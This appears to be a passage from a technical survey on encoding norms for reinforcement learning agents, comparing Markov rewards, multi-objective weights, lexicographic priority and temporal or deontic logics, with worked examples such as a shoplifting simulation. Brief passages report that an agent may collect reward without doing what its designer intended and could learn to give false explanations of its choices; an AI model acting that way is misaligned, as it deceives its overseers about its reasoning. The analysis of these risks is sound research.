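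An agent can sometimes learn the machine instead of having someone supply it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), the agent does not know in advance when it will receive a reward. For example, it might be rewarded for serving food only if it has washed its hands and kept them clean since. The agent learns an automaton from its experience and adds the automaton's state to its description of the world, which makes the reward Markov. The agent in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) infers a similar machine by running experiments on its environment. These methods provide the kind of mechanism that Kasenberg and colleagues asked for, but only for an agent that receives the rewards, and an agent that only watches people follow a norm has less information to learn from.

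A Markov reward can express a norm like the waiter's once the state includes the right finite memory, so the limit comes from the state description rather than from rewards themselves. This weakens the 2017 example as an argument against rewards in general, but the example is still a good argument against fitting a reward to whatever states the agent happens to have.

### When several policies are acceptable

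The waiter's norms allow only one correct course of action. A norm can also allow several courses but not mixtures of them. For example, people walking down a corridor may keep left or keep right, as long as they do not switch sides.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of finite sequences of states and actions, and they show that each kind includes such cases. One example is a robot in a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. They assume a finite environment with a fixed discount factor, deterministic Markov rewards and deterministic stationary policies, and they judge a policy by its expected return from the starting state.

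The corridor shows why. Suppose it has two stretches, and the state records which stretch the robot is in but not which side it took before. Let the reward for going left or right be L₁ or R₁ in the first stretch, and L₂ or R₂ in the second, after discounting. The four routes earn:

- left throughout: L₁ + L₂
- right throughout: R₁ + R₂
- left, then right: L₁ + R₂
- right, then left: R₁ + L₂

The rewards for the two acceptable routes add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. No choice of values can therefore give each acceptable route a higher reward than each unacceptable one. One extra piece of memory again solves the problem, because the designer can then reward the robot for staying on the side it chose first.

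Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and used a linear program to check whether a suitable reward existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. But real norms are not random sets of policies, so the experiment does not show how often designers will run into the problem.

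Another solution is to use several rewards and set a minimum for each. Shuwa Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), proved that such minimums can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the corridor, ignoring discounting, let one reward be 1 for going left in the first stretch and −1 for going left in the second, and let the other reward be its negative. If the robot must earn at least −½ on each, both consistent routes pass and both inconsistent ones fail. But a robot that tosses a coin in each stretch also passes, because it expects to earn 0 on both rewards, even though it switches sides half the time. A designer would have to rule out this robot separately, since Miura's result covers only deterministic policies.

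### What more memory cannot repair

The "reward hypothesis", which Richard Sutton proposed, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly which goals it covers. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. Four classic axioms, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, are necessary and sufficient for such a preference to amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function u:

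- Completeness: any two distributions can be compared, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

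These four axioms give a reward that depends on history. The reward for a transition t after a history h is the utility it adds, u(h followed by t) − u(h). To make the reward Markov, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, under which putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The transition may therefore shrink the difference but not reverse it. With all five axioms, the utility of t followed by h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r is a Markov reward and the discount factor γ may vary from one transition to another.

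The waiter's norms violate the fifth axiom because turning towards the dining room is better than turning towards the kitchen if the waiter has just left the kitchen, and worse if it has just left the dining room. The corridor norm violates the axiom too. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others resolved a similar example by constructing a richer state.

Norms that violate the other axioms are harder to deal with. In the earlier example, a parent had promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child needed to go to hospital. If getting the child to hospital has lexicographic priority, the best outcome is that she does both, the next best is that the child gets to hospital but she misses dinner, and the worst is that the child does not get to hospital. The continuity axiom requires some lottery between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as missing dinner.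 But a lottery with any chance of the worst outcome is worse than missing dinner, and otherwise it is better. No lottery is therefore exactly as good, and remembering more about the past does not create one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result for MDPs. They consider several Markov rewards, such as one for each norm, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if that reward is a weighted sum of the original ones. Lexicographic priority fails this test whenever at least two of the rewards differ in a way that affects the ranking. However large the weight on the higher norm, some two policies differ so little on it that a gain on the lower norm outweighs the loss.

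The result depends on a strict definition of expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones, because a learning algorithm often stops before it reaches the best policy. They note that if the reward only has to make one policy optimal, some Markov reward can do this for any stationary deterministic policy. In a known environment, a heavy enough weight can therefore still select the policy that lexicographic priority would choose, even though it misranks some other policies.

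A reward function cannot represent incomparable obligations, because they violate completeness. It gives every policy a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It can represent a tie between Ada's circus trip and her meeting, but not the view that neither is better and they are not equally good.

### Avoiding rare disasters

Some norms concern how harm is spread across possible outcomes. An office might prefer a robot that briefly interrupts someone every day to one that usually interrupts nobody but occasionally wrecks a whole meeting, even if the second robot does less harm on average. In Skalse and Abate's numerical example, a designer may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5.

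Economists usually represent this kind of caution with a concave function, such as a logarithm, under which each further gain adds less. Skalse and Abate prove that no new Markov reward can have a total equal to the logarithm of the old total for every conceivable sequence of states and actions if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Under these conditions, the only order-preserving changes a new Markov reward can make to the total are to multiply it by a positive number and add a constant.

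The restriction to every conceivable sequence matters because in a tree-shaped environment, where each state reveals the whole path that led to it, the designer can turn the old total into almost any function of itself. Bowling and colleagues likewise say that adding information to the state fixes their example of a risk-averse agent, which needs to know what it has already earned to decide whether to take more.

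### Comparing rewards with other formalisms

Despite these limits, logic is not more expressive than reward overall. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. They rank policies under LTL by the probability of satisfying a formula. On this measure, LTL and reward machines can each express tasks that the other cannot.

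A robot that goes straight to the grid's upper-right cell and one that wanders for an hour first satisfy the formula Fr equally well, provided both are certain to arrive. A discounted reward for arriving, however, is larger for the direct route. A reward machine can also penalize each violation, whereas a formula such as G¬u is false after the first violation, and further violations don't change its value.

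The comparison covers only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state without memory, because Subramani and colleagues wanted their results to apply to common learning algorithms. No stationary policy follows the waiter's norms, so in that example the comparison would be between rankings of policies that all violate them. Subramani and colleagues also suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their ordering is practical to optimise in general.

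### Permissions and keeping options open

A reward function has no separate way to express permission. A designer permits an action by leaving out the penalty, but the penalty is also missing when nobody has considered the action. The reward function is therefore the same for a town that explicitly permits notices and a town with no rule about them.

Some permissions also impose duties on others. If the residents of a care home may go out whenever they like, a robot should not leave a trolley where it traps them inside. This duty concerns what the residents could do, whether or not anyone tries to leave. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

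They represent such a task by a reward that depends on the environment's transition function as well as on the state and action. They prove that, for any one known environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as this reward. But no single Markov reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition function makes no real difference.

Suppose the care home has a front door and a back door. If the back door is always locked, a trolley left at the front door can trap people inside, so the designer should penalise the robot for leaving it there. If the back door opens, the same act traps nobody and needs no penalty. When the state records only the trolley's position, no single reward function is right for both cases. The designer can add "back door locked" to the state, but would have to think of every such fact in advance. The 2021 paper by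 Abel and colleagues contains a related theorem, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

A reward can therefore protect a permitted option in a building the designer knows, but the protection may fail when the robot moves to another building. This is an inference from the theorem, since Skalse and Abate discuss ability, not permission. For example, a resident may be able to enter the medicine store without being allowed to, or be allowed to go out but unable to manage the stairs. LTL does not help either, because its formulas describe only what actually happens in a run. Skalse and Abate point instead to computation tree logic, whose formulas can refer to different possible futures.

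Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, cite the limits of scalar rewards as a reason to separate an agent's mission from its norms. In their example, a home-care robot receives more reward for finishing its tasks quickly. Its norms are that breakfast usually follows the shower, that medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and that the robot may let the person linger over coffee. They express the mission as a reward and the norms as a constraint in a deontic logic, which is built on a probabilistic logic related to computation tree logic. Their algorithm improves the policy step by step within that constraint. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall, and illustrate it on small MDPs. They have not yet addressed conflicting norms.

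## Conflicting norms as a sum of rewards

A reward function turns a conflict between norms into a trade-off between numbers. For example, the household robot should keep quiet while someone is on the phone and speak up if there is smoke. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it loses 1 point for interrupting and 50 for failing to warn. If there is smoke during a phone call, the robot loses fewer points by speaking, so it speaks.

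Normative explosion cannot happen here because the robot only adds up the penalties for actions it can take. It never merges two obligations into an impossible one. Its other norms, such as locking the front door at night, keep the same penalties. In a finite MDP some policy has the highest expected return, so the robot always has a best action, and if two actions tie, either will do.

But the penalty treats breaking an obligation like any other loss of reward. If the robot also loses 1 point for a detour of a few metres, the detour counts as equally bad as interrupting a phone call, and the total doesn't show which of the two broke a duty and which was only inconvenient. The finished policy lists only an action for each state, so someone who inspects it can see that the robot speaks when there is smoke and a phone call, but not that it broke one norm to keep another.

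### Keeping the rewards apart

Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that reward-based agents in general cannot tell which normative alternatives exist in a situation, because their policies do not explicitly represent normative principles. The robot can break either the phone norm or the smoke norm. The argument is correct if the robot has only a return of −1 for speaking and −50 for silence, because nobody can recover the two norms from those numbers.

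It is much weaker against *multi-objective* reinforcement learning, where the reward is a vector (R₁, …, Rₙ) with one component for each objective, and every policy has a vector of expected returns. With the phone norm first and the smoke norm second, speaking is worth (−1, 0) and silence (0, −50), so the vectors show which norm each action would break and how badly. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses vector rewards to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends them for systems that must respect several values at once, such as personal freedom and social harmony, with a separate objective for each.

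The vector still omits some of the information in the norms. A component of −5 could mean five certain interruptions or a one-in-ten chance of fifty. The number also leaves out the norm's condition and exceptions, so the robot could report that speaking carries a penalty of 1 on the phone objective, but not that the penalty disappears if the caller invites it to interrupt. The designer has to store that information separately.

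In the workshop paper *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), Knoks and Slavkovik reach a similar view from philosophy. Much like Ross, they distinguish what is required overall from the reasons that contribute to it. When someone misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child, the broken promise still explains why an apology is due. A single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason. They also doubt that reasons are just numbers that can always be added up. Using several reward functions partly solves the first problem, since each can represent a different reason.

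One example that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss is a system by Noothigattu and colleagues that trained the video-game character Pac-Man to score well without eating ghosts. The system learned a reward from demonstrations of the desired play, and this reward mixed game points with the intended moral penalty. Knoks and Slavkovik see little prospect of separating the moral reasons from the rest. They judge designs by how well they fit the categories of moral philosophy. This test does not measure how an agent behaves, and they do not claim that it should settle the matter.

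### The price of shoplifting

The simulated shop of Arnold and colleagues shows how a penalty for breaking a norm works. The agent has 50 dollars and finds a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to it. It can pick the trinket up, put it down, buy it or leave. Leaving with the trinket earns a reward of 30 if the agent paid and 60 if it didn't. A thief who gets caught also loses 100, and each step in the shop reduces the reward by 0.1. Arnold and colleagues point out that the agent will learn to steal if the risk of getting caught or the fine is low enough, or if the trinket is too expensive to be worth buying.

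They do not calculate any thresholds, but one follows from their numbers if we leave out the small time penalty. If p is the chance of being caught, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, so stealing is worth more whenever p is below 0.3.

We can now add a norm penalty w, which the agent incurs whenever it leaves with an unpaid trinket, caught or not. Buying is then better if w is greater than 30 − 100p, the price minus the expected fine. If the chance of being caught is 10%, w must exceed 20.

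If the price rises to 70, the agent cannot afford the trinket, and would lose 10 by buying it even if it could. Its best lawful option is to leave with nothing, which is worth 0. Theft is still worth 50 before the norm penalty, so w must now exceed 50. Other changes to the shop move the threshold too:

| Trinket's value | Price | Chance of being caught | Best lawful option | Theft before the norm penalty | w must exceed |
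|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 10% | buy (30) | 50 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 1% | buy (30) | 59 | 29 |
| 60 | 70 | 10% | leave (0) | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 150 | 10% | leave (0) | 190 | 190 |

A penalty of 25 prevents theft only in the first of the four shops, although the norm is the same in all of them. For a trinket worth 60, any penalty above 60 is enough, whatever the price and the risk. But a designer can rely on that bound only if the shops never stock anything more valuable.

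A second norm makes the threshold harder to predict. Suppose the agent has promised to bring the trinket to someone and loses 30 if it leaves without it. At a price of 70, it cannot keep the promise without stealing, so the norms conflict. The penalty for theft is 65, more than twice the penalty for breaking the promise. With a 10% chance of being caught, stealing is worth 50 − 65 = −15 and leaving is worth −30. The agent therefore steals, even though the designer ranked theft as worse, because the trinket's value to the agent offsets part of the penalty for theft.

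### Linear weights and strict priority

The shop uses *linear weighting*. The designer chooses a weight for each objective, and the agent maximises the weighted sum w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ, where Vᵢ is the policy's expected return on objective i. The ratio of two weights determines how much return on one objective the agent will give up for more return on the other. An ordinary single-reward learning algorithm can then train the agent.

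Lexicographic priority sets no exchange rate between objectives, because a lower objective only breaks ties on the higher ones. If the ban on theft comes first, the promise second and money last, the agent buys the trinket at a price of 30 and leaves without it at 70, regardless of the fine or the trinket's value.

Linear weights can also miss a compromise that the designer wants. Imagine an office robot with three possible delivery routes:

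- The fast route earns 10 points a day and causes ten interruptions.
- The middle route earns 4 and causes five.
- The slow route earns 0 and causes none.

With a penalty w for each interruption, the fast, middle and slow routes are worth 10 − 10w, 4 − 5w and 0. The fast route is best if w is below 1, and the slow route if w is above 1. No value of w makes the middle route best, so a designer cannot get the robot to take it by adjusting w. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the *convex hull* as the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for some choice of weights, and the middle route is outside this set.

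Strict priority is easier to reproduce. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and for any weights at least one of them is optimal. Some of these policies achieve the best possible return on the norm, and the rest fall short. Let δ be the smallest shortfall. Let D be the most that a policy that falls short can gain on the task over the best policy that doesn't. If the weight on the norm is greater than D/δ, every policy that falls short loses more on the norm than it gains on the task. The agent therefore chooses a policy that is optimal under strict priority.

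The argument requires δ to be greater than zero, which is always true for a finite set of policies but may not be for an infinite one. Suppose a car can exceed the speed limit by any amount x, and receives a reward of x and a penalty of wx² for doing so. The total, x − wx², is largest at x = 1/(2w). Increasing w makes the car speed by less, but no finite w makes it stay within the limit. A fixed penalty for any speeding, however slight, would make δ greater than zero.

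### Computing the smallest sufficient weight

A designer who knows that some weight is large enough still has to find it. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), prove that such a weight exists under one condition and give an algorithm to find it. They cite the shop as a case where the agent must never make the trade, because a robot sent to buy something should never decide to steal it.

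The agent receives three rewards: one for its own task, a negative one when it breaks a norm, and a positive one when it does something praiseworthy. A policy is *ethical* if it gets the highest possible return on both the norm reward and the praise reward. An ethical policy is *ethical-optimal* if no other ethical policy does better on the task. The agent's total reward is the task reward plus a weight w times the sum of the norm and praise rewards.

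The algorithm adapts *convex hull value iteration*, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan introduced in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each action in each state and repeatedly updates it to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. Barrett and Narayanan's version instead stores a set of vectors, which contains the best values for every choice of weights. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), each update pools the sets for all actions available in a next state and weights them by the probability of reaching that state. Each update also discards vectors that are not best for any weights.

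Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then find the minimum weight in three steps:

1. They compute the part of the convex hull that belongs to weights of the form (1, w, w), because their theorem guarantees that some weight of this form works.
2. They pick out the policies in it with the highest return on the norm and praise rewards.
3. They find a w for which these policies beat all the others in every state. This means solving a list of linear inequalities in a single unknown.

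Most of the computing time goes into the first step.

They test the method on the Public Civility Game. Two agents walk towards their goals, and garbage blocks the way of the one that is learning. It gets 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for every other step, −10 for throwing the garbage at the other agent, and 10 for pushing it into a bin. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

| Policy | Task return | Norm return | Praise return | Optimal when w is |
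|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Respect the other agent but do not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 or more |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight w to 0.71, and an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, took the garbage to the bin. A weight of 0.24 is enough to make the agent follow the norm against throwing garbage. The additional weight is needed to make it take the garbage to the bin, a praiseworthy act that many people would not consider a duty.

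A weight just above the minimum also leaves little room for error. At 0.71, the bin policy is worth 0.59 + 0.71 × 2.4 ≈ 2.29, against 2.27 for the policy that only respects the other agent. A learner that estimates these values with an error of a few hundredths could choose the wrong policy. This did not happen in one tiny game, but a designer with a larger problem would probably want a larger margin.

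*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) applies the same theorem to an agent with a single reward for complying with norms. Like the original, it assumes that at least one ethical policy exists.

### When the values themselves conflict

That assumption limits the theorem to conflicts between ethics and self-interest. It excludes conflicts between two duties, which deontic logicians worried about most. In the 2021 paper, an ethical policy must do as well as possible on every ethical objective at once, and the theorem requires at least one such policy to exist. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend this requirement as the principle that "ought" implies "can". If Ada's promise to her son and her committee meeting were separate ethical objectives, no policy would be ethical, and the theorem would not provide a weight.

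Later work handles conflicts between values by ranking them. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, combine multi-objective learning with linear programming to handle several ordered values. Their example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement, which here means the vehicle's own task. The vehicle learns different behaviour when the order changes. They also use an artificial environment to measure how the amount of computation grows with the number of values.

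A larger weight does not mean a more important norm, because a sufficient weight depends on what the agent could gain by breaking the norm in that environment. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) calculates penalties for ranked norms written as logical formulas. In one test, a simulated merchant must reach a market before sunset and, less importantly, keep out of dangerous areas, but it cannot reach the market without crossing one. The penalty weight was 15.5 for the more important norm and 57.5 for the less important one.

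Knoks and Slavkovik raise two objections to the ordered-value approach. First, a fixed ranking puts values in the same order in every situation, whereas philosophers commonly hold that the relative importance of welfare and promises can reverse from one situation to another. Saving the child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, but a promise to give evidence in court may matter more than sparing someone a mild headache. Second, they consider achievement a non-moral value, and unless it is ranked last, the agent will sometimes put its own task ahead of a moral value.

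The objection about fixed rankings affects weighted sums less, because a reward can depend on severity. If the penalty is 2 for a headache, 50 for a broken promise and 100,000 for a death, the agent will break a promise to prevent a death but not to prevent a headache. A lexicographic ranking could do the same only if the designer split "welfare" into several objectives and placed them at different levels.

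### Severity, risk and doubt

Weighted rewards have another advantage when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the household robot's smoke sensor is unreliable. If the probability of smoke is q, staying silent has an expected penalty of 50q and speaking has a penalty of 1, so the robot should interrupt when q is above 2%. With a rule of the form "if there is smoke, speak", someone must decide how probable smoke has to be before the condition counts as true. Strict priority for the smoke norm would make the robot interrupt at any probability above zero.

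Rules can also deadlock an agent. Tennant and colleagues recall an Isaac Asimov story in which moving in either direction makes a robot more likely to break one of its laws, so it stays still and puts its human colleagues in great danger. They add that researchers have reported similar deadlocks in experiments with "ethical" robots. A reward function that penalises the danger to the colleagues would penalise standing still, so the robot would move if moving carried a smaller penalty.

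Expected totals, however, can hide how violations are distributed. If the office robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between the fast and slow routes, it averages 5 points and five interruptions a day. This beats the middle route, which earns 4 points for the same number of interruptions. But on half of all days there are ten interruptions, which would break a rule of "no more than five a day".

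*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) distinguishes two objectives. The first applies a utility function to each episode's totals and then averages the results. The second averages the totals and then applies the function. With a large penalty for exceeding five interruptions, the first objective penalises the coin-tossing robot on half its days, while the second never penalises it because its average is exactly five. The two objectives can differ only if the utility function is non-linear, so a plain weighted sum cannot express the daily limit. A graph of average reward against average violations also cannot show which objective an agent is following.

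Weights can also represent doubt about which moral view is correct. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this kind of doubt. Neufeld and colleagues list it among the methods that design rewards from given norms or values. The simplest approach turns a conflict between moral views into a weighted sum by multiplying each view's reward by the probability that the view is right and adding the results.

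Adding rewards across moral theories is difficult because the theories need a common unit. In the dilemma that Abel and colleagues borrowed from Armstrong, killing scored 1.5 and baking scored 0.5 when the agent could not ask which was ethical. If the designer had made the cake worth 10 points instead of 1, baking would have scored 5 and the agent would have baked. Neither moral view determines whether a cake should count for 1 or 10, so the agent's action depends on the designer's choice of units.

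### Moral rewards for learning agents

In the examples so far, the designer penalises particular violations, but a designer can also derive the reward from a general moral principle. Tennant and colleagues call this an *intrinsic reward* and discuss versions based on traditional moral frameworks, including deontology, which judges acts by rules, and consequentialism, which judges them by their results.

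A game with invented payoffs shows how the frameworks differ. Two players each choose to cooperate or to exploit the other. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both exploit. If only one exploits, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. A selfish agent exploits regardless of what its partner does.

A deontological designer might subtract 3 for exploiting a partner who cooperates. This reduces the payoff for doing so from 4 to 1, so the agent cooperates with a cooperative partner. It still exploits an exploitative one, which the rule does not cover. A consequentialist designer might replace the agent's payoff with the sum of both players' payoffs. Against an exploitative partner, cooperating then earns 4 and exploiting earns 2, so the agent cooperates and its partner receives the entire payoff. Adding the two rewards resolves such disagreements, but the result depends on their relative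 weights.

The same method can train agents built on large language models. The model picks its move by producing text, the designer calculates a reward from the move, and training makes rewarded moves more likely. In their manifesto, Tennant and colleagues include this kind of fine-tuning among their case studies of combining explicit principles with learning. They cite earlier experiments as evidence of its promise, but focus more on comparing approaches than on results, which they expect to become outdated as models improve. They also warn that if designers rely on learning alone, an agent may collect the reward without doing what the designer intended, and fine-tuning may add only a "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unchanged model.

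Unlike a table of actions, a language model can generate an explanation of which norm it put first. But a reward calculated from the move alone doesn't depend on whether the stated reason influenced the choice. A model trained this way could therefore learn to make the right moves while generating false explanations for them.

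## Which norms temporal logic can express

The formula G¬u kept the robot out of the grid's forbidden cell, but it does not express the prohibition. If the robot enters the cell, the formula becomes false even though the cell is still forbidden.

The claim that LTL can represent norms has two versions. The stronger is that some formula means "p is obligatory". The weaker is that some formula is true of exactly those runs in which the agent does what it ought to do. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the two.

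### A privacy law in LTL

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tested LTL on a fictional Privacy Act based on Australian law. It has three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

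Suppose a firm without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it. But the firm never had permission to collect personal information, so it also had no permission to collect medical information, and nothing excuses that second offence. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed, though he calls this only a "pseudo empirical" check.

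Let A mean that the firm collects personal information, B that it destroys that information, C that it has a court order, and D that it collects medical information. Governatori used G for prohibitions, so G¬A means "A is forbidden". He used F for permissions because "permitted" means "not forbidden" and the negation of G¬A is FA.

His first attempt failed immediately. It stated the duty to destroy the information as a conditional that begins "if A is forbidden and A happens", or G¬A ∧ A. This condition is never true, because G covers the present moment too. His revised version had four formulas:

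| Formula | What it should mean | What it means in LTL |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (G¬A ∨ F(A ∧ FB)) | Without an order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it | The same, roughly |
| C → FA | An order permits collecting personal information | If there is an order, someone will collect personal information |
| G¬A → G¬D | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | If nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information |
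| FA → FD | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | If someone will collect personal information, someone will collect medical information |

The firm destroyed the personal information, had no court order, and collected both kinds of information. These facts make all four formulas true, so software that checked the formulas would wrongly clear the firm.

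Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was at fault, because "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They sorted the possible runs with three formulas of their own, given here in slightly simplified form:

- Full compliance: G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weak compliance, where the firm makes up for every illegal collection of personal information: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
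- Violation: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB)))

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The firm's run satisfies the third, because it collected medical information without an order. FB sets no deadline for destroying the data, so a firm could keep it for twenty years first. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a time limit, and that LTL can also express "not read until destroyed".

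Governatori had already conceded that his example shows a problem with one way of translating norms into LTL, not with LTL itself. He accepted that someone could work out which runs are lawful and write LTL formulas that allow only those runs, but he thought this useless because people would have to do the legal reasoning first.

The reply does depend on such reasoning. Its formulas have no symbol for permission and use C wherever the Act refers to permission to collect personal information, because under this Act only a court order gives that permission. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, someone would have to notice that the change also affects medical information and rewrite that part of the formulas too. A deontic rule such as "if A is permitted, so is D" would need no change. So Alechina and colleagues showed that LTL can pick out the lawful runs, while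 Governatori wanted a logic that could represent the Act's own rules.

### Can a formula mean "p is obligatory"?

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) names two ways a temporal logic formula can represent a norm. An *explicit* representation means "p is obligatory when q", and an *implicit* representation describes the runs that comply. The paper offers a proof that explicit representation is impossible.

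In their definition, a run complies with the obligation O(p|q) if there is no moment when q is true and p is false. The conjecture they set out to refute has two parts. The first is that some LTL formula, here called θ, directly represents O(p|q). The second is that a run complies with O(p|q) exactly when θ is true of it. They also assume that there is at least one obligation that some run complies with. The proof then goes as follows:

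1. Suppose the conjecture is true. Take an obligation O(p|q) and a run σ that complies with it.
2. By the second part of the conjecture, θ is true of σ.
3. Since θ means that p is obligatory when q, ¬θ should mean that p is not obligatory when q.
4. "p is not obligatory when q" is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so σ complies with it.
5. Therefore ¬θ is true of σ.
6. Both θ and ¬θ are true of σ, which is a contradiction.

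Step 5 does not follow from the conjecture as stated, because the conjecture's second part connects compliance with truth only for obligations, and step 5 applies it to a negated obligation. For example, if θ is G(q → p), then θ is true of exactly the runs that comply, and ¬θ is true of exactly the runs that do not. This satisfies the second part without contradiction.

The proof works if "directly represents" also requires the formula for a permission to be true of every run that complies with the permission. Every run complies with a permission, so ¬θ would have to be true of every run and θ of none, including the runs that keep the obligation. But this argument applies to any logic in which exactly one of a formula and its negation is true of each run, so it isn't specific to time or to LTL. It shows that complying with a norm differs from making a sentence true.

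A simpler reason to doubt that LTL can represent obligations explicitly is that the same events can occur under different norms. Suppose one café bans dogs and another doesn't, but nobody ever brings a dog to either. If the same things happen in both, every LTL formula about those events has the same truth value in both, yet "dogs are forbidden" is true in only one. A designer could add a proposition called "dogs forbidden" to the labels, but in LTL it would be just another fact, with no connection to what the customers ought to do.

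If Gp stood for "p is obligatory", then a violation would be Gp ∧ ¬p, which is a contradiction and so implies everything. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) reports this argument from other researchers. The problem resembles normative explosion, but it needs only one broken obligation and no conflict between obligations.

### Writing formulas for compliant behaviour

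An implicit representation of a single obligation is easy to write. The runs that comply with O(p|q) are those that satisfy G(q → p).

LTL has no way to let one rule defeat another, so the designer has to write exceptions into the conditions. If p is obligatory in general but the agent has permission not to do it when q holds, the formula is G(¬q → p). Conflicts work in the same way. For the household robot, whose smoke rule is stronger than its phone rule, the formula is

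G(smoke → speak) ∧ G((phone ∧ ¬smoke) → ¬speak)

This gives the right behaviour until the designer deletes the smoke rule. The remaining half still lets the robot talk over a phone call whenever there is smoke.

Neufeld and colleagues avoid this by keeping the norms as rules in defeasible deontic logic and generating the formula from them. For every possible set of true propositions, their algorithm treats those propositions as facts and uses a theorem prover to derive what the norms make obligatory. If something is obligatory but the prover cannot show that it is true, the final formula forbids that set.

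A small example in Neufeld's thesis has two propositions, *on* (the lights are on) and *empty* (the room is empty). One rule requires the agent to save electricity when the room is empty, and another specifies that having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The algorithm checks four sets:

| What is true | Is saving electricity obligatory? | Is the agent saving it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
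| neither | no | yes | allowed |
| *empty* | yes | yes | allowed |
| *on* | no | no | allowed |
| *on* and *empty* | yes | no | bad |

The formula is therefore G¬(on ∧ empty). This also partly answers Governatori's objection, because the theorem prover does the normative reasoning, so nobody has to work out the lawful runs by hand. However, the number of sets doubles with each new proposition.

However, the published recipe for the formula contains a mistake. For each bad set, it forbids the combination of propositions that are true in the set but leaves out the ones that are false. With the single norm O(p|q), the only bad set is the one where q is true and p is false, so the recipe gives G¬q, which forbids q even when the agent does p as it should. If p is obligatory unconditionally, the set in which nothing is true is bad, and the recipe turns it into a formula that no run can satisfy.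 The light-switch example works only because both propositions are true in its one bad set.

Neufeld and colleagues state a theorem that the formula is true of exactly the compliant runs, but these cases are counterexamples. Including the false propositions in the recipe as well fixes the problem. O(p|q) then gives G¬(q ∧ ¬p), which is equivalent to G(q → p).

### Norms about actions

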